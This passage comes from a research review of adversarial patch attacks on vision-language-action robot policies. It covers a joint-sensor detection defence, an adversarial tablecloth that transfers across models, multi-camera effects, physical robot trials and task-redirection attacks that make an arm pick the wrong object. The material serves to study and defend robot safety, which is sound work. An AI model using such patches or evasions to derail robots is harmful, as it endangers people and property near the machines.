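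The researchers set the detection threshold without adversarial patches, so that random-noise patches on training images would trigger false alarms less than 5% of the time. The defence then detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. Under the *VLA-Hijack* attack, it raised average task success in LIBERO from 2.0% to 62.3% for OpenVLA and from 21.3% to 89.3% for π0. With the picture of a second arm in view, it raised task success to 60.3% and 83.0%. Task success without an attack hardly changed.

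An attacker who knows about the defence might try to keep D low. When the researchers added this goal to UADA on OpenVLA, the patch either remained detectable or did little more harm than random noise. A penalty for changing the real arm's features had a similar effect. This supports the idea that the attack works by disturbing how the policy represents its arm, but the penalty may also have prevented other disruption, because an encoder mixes information from across the image.

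Using this defence on another arm would require that arm's shape, its joint readings, a calibrated camera and a new set of ordinary images, but no retraining of the policy. A robot without reliable joint sensors couldn't use it. On a humanoid with a camera in its head, the system would also have to track the head's movement. A drone's forward camera may not show any part of the drone, so the defence would have nothing to compare. An attack that imitates the robot's body might also have little to exploit in that case.

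Even a small error in the camera's position can look like an attack. When the view rotated by 3 degrees, the disagreement score for OpenVLA was higher than in the normal view in about 85% of comparisons. The method can therefore help operators notice a knocked camera, but they must recalibrate it after every change. The method can't detect an attack that hides or disguises an object while leaving the arm's features intact.

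### Different camera views

A pattern placed in the scene has to work from every angle a camera sees it from. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RefCloth* with a 60 by 40 centimetre adversarial tablecloth. They computed its pattern on OpenVLA-OFT, using simulated images from four Spatial tasks, and tried it on π0 and π0.5 in all four LIBERO suites.

| Scene | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75% | 94.00% |
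| Plain cloth | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Random patterns, average of three | 56.00% | 86.42% |
| Optimised pattern | 13.25% | 49.00% |

The optimised cloth lowered success by 43 points more than random patterns on π0 and 37 points more on π0.5. Both gaps are strong evidence of transfer, and the π0.5 result is striking because transferred patches had mostly failed against that policy. The cloth's size probably helps, as it can fill more than half of the wrist camera's image. It also changes the background behind every object on it, whereas a small patch directly affects only one area.

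The researchers then varied which of π0.5's two cameras saw the optimised pattern and which saw the plain cloth. In the Object suite, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of runs when both cameras saw the plain cloth, 88% when only the main camera saw the pattern, 75% when only the wrist camera did, and 34% when both did. The single-camera losses of 10 and 23 points add up to 33, far less than the 64 points lost when both cameras saw the pattern, so a clean view from one camera protected the policy considerably.

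This suggests that the number and placement of cameras could matter as much as the choice of policy. A robot with no wrist camera would avoid the more harmful view, but it would also have no second image to rely on. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, because π0.5 always received both images and the cameras stayed in their usual positions.

### Trials on real robots

Tests on real robots usually involve few runs. Lu and colleagues tested their patches on a real robot running a policy they treated as a black box. The robot failed in every trial, including three with the patch in different places, but they call these results qualitative. They also argue that physical transfer is harder than transfer in simulation, partly because smoothed trajectories and mechanical redundancy can compensate for some wrong decisions.

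The joint-sensor defence has a clearer physical test. OpenVLA controlled a real WidowX AI arm, which had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, in 5 of 20 with a patch, and in 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The fall from 19 to 5 is too large to be chance, but without a random-patch control we can't tell how much of it was due to the patch being adversarial. The test also covers only one task.

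Targeted attacks can sometimes work on physical robots too. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested printed patches on a GR00T policy adapted to an SO-101 arm. The robot was told to pick up a toy bee, and the patches were meant to make it pick up a watch instead. It picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials with the new patch and 4 of 15 with an older kind. If the two patches were equally effective, a gap of that size would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. GR00T is designed for humanoid robots, but this test used a single arm, so it isn't evidence of how a humanoid would respond.

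Some physical experiments also move an attack between models. Lu, Jiang and colleagues used the patch computed for FastWAM unchanged on DreamWAM, with both policies controlling the same kind of arm, an SO-101. They ran 50 trials per model and condition. *AttackVLA* (2025) reimplemented an existing targeted attack for π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, which tests whether the method works outside a simulator rather than whether one patch works on two bodies.

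The closest test with two-armed robots is *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers optimised the surface of a small sphere in RoboTwin, using only the outputs of π0 and RDT, a policy that generates actions by diffusion. Adding the sphere to the scene lowered the two policies' average success across 13 tasks by 31.2% to 39.9%. These figures compare scenes with and without the sphere, so they include any harm a plain sphere would do. The researchers then placed a physical version in front of a real two-armed robot and reported a sim-to-real transfer rate of 81.4% to 82.2%.

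This experiment shows that one pattern can harm two quite different policies when the attacker optimises it on both. It didn't test transfer to an unseen model, and the robot had two arms in both settings.

### Changing only the arm

None of these experiments computed a patch for a policy on one arm and then tested the same patch and policy on another arm, with a random-patch control on both. The BridgeData V2 results come closest, but the cameras, scenes and surrogate's training changed along with the arm, and the test moved from photographs to simulation. None of the experiments changed only the gripper or moved a camera after computing the patch. All the robots were arms, so the results are at best indirect evidence about walking humanoids, drones and cars.

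Researchers can compare an attack's effects on two robot arms only if the policy works well on both without an attack. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports attacks on OpenVLA controlling a simulated Google Robot, but leaves out the WidowX because OpenVLA succeeded only about 1% of the time with it. Even on the Google Robot, OpenVLA picked up a drinks can in only 10% of runs without an attack. Two attacks raised its success on that task by 28 and 33 percentage points, apparently by disrupting whatever was making it fail. On the other three tasks, the stronger of the two attacks lowered success by 20 to 45 points.

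CronusVLA would be a better choice. Li and colleagues trained its large version on data from both robots, and in simulation it succeeded 78.6% of the time with the Google Robot and 60.4% with the WidowX. Researchers could compute a patch on images of one robot and test it on the other without changing the policy's parameters. They would also need to test a patch on the same robot it was computed for, doing this for each robot, to check that CronusVLA can be attacked at all. The two robots' standard tasks differ, so the fairest test would place both arms in the same scene with the same camera. If the patch worked only on the arm it was computed for, the policy's weakness would depend on the body as well as on the model.
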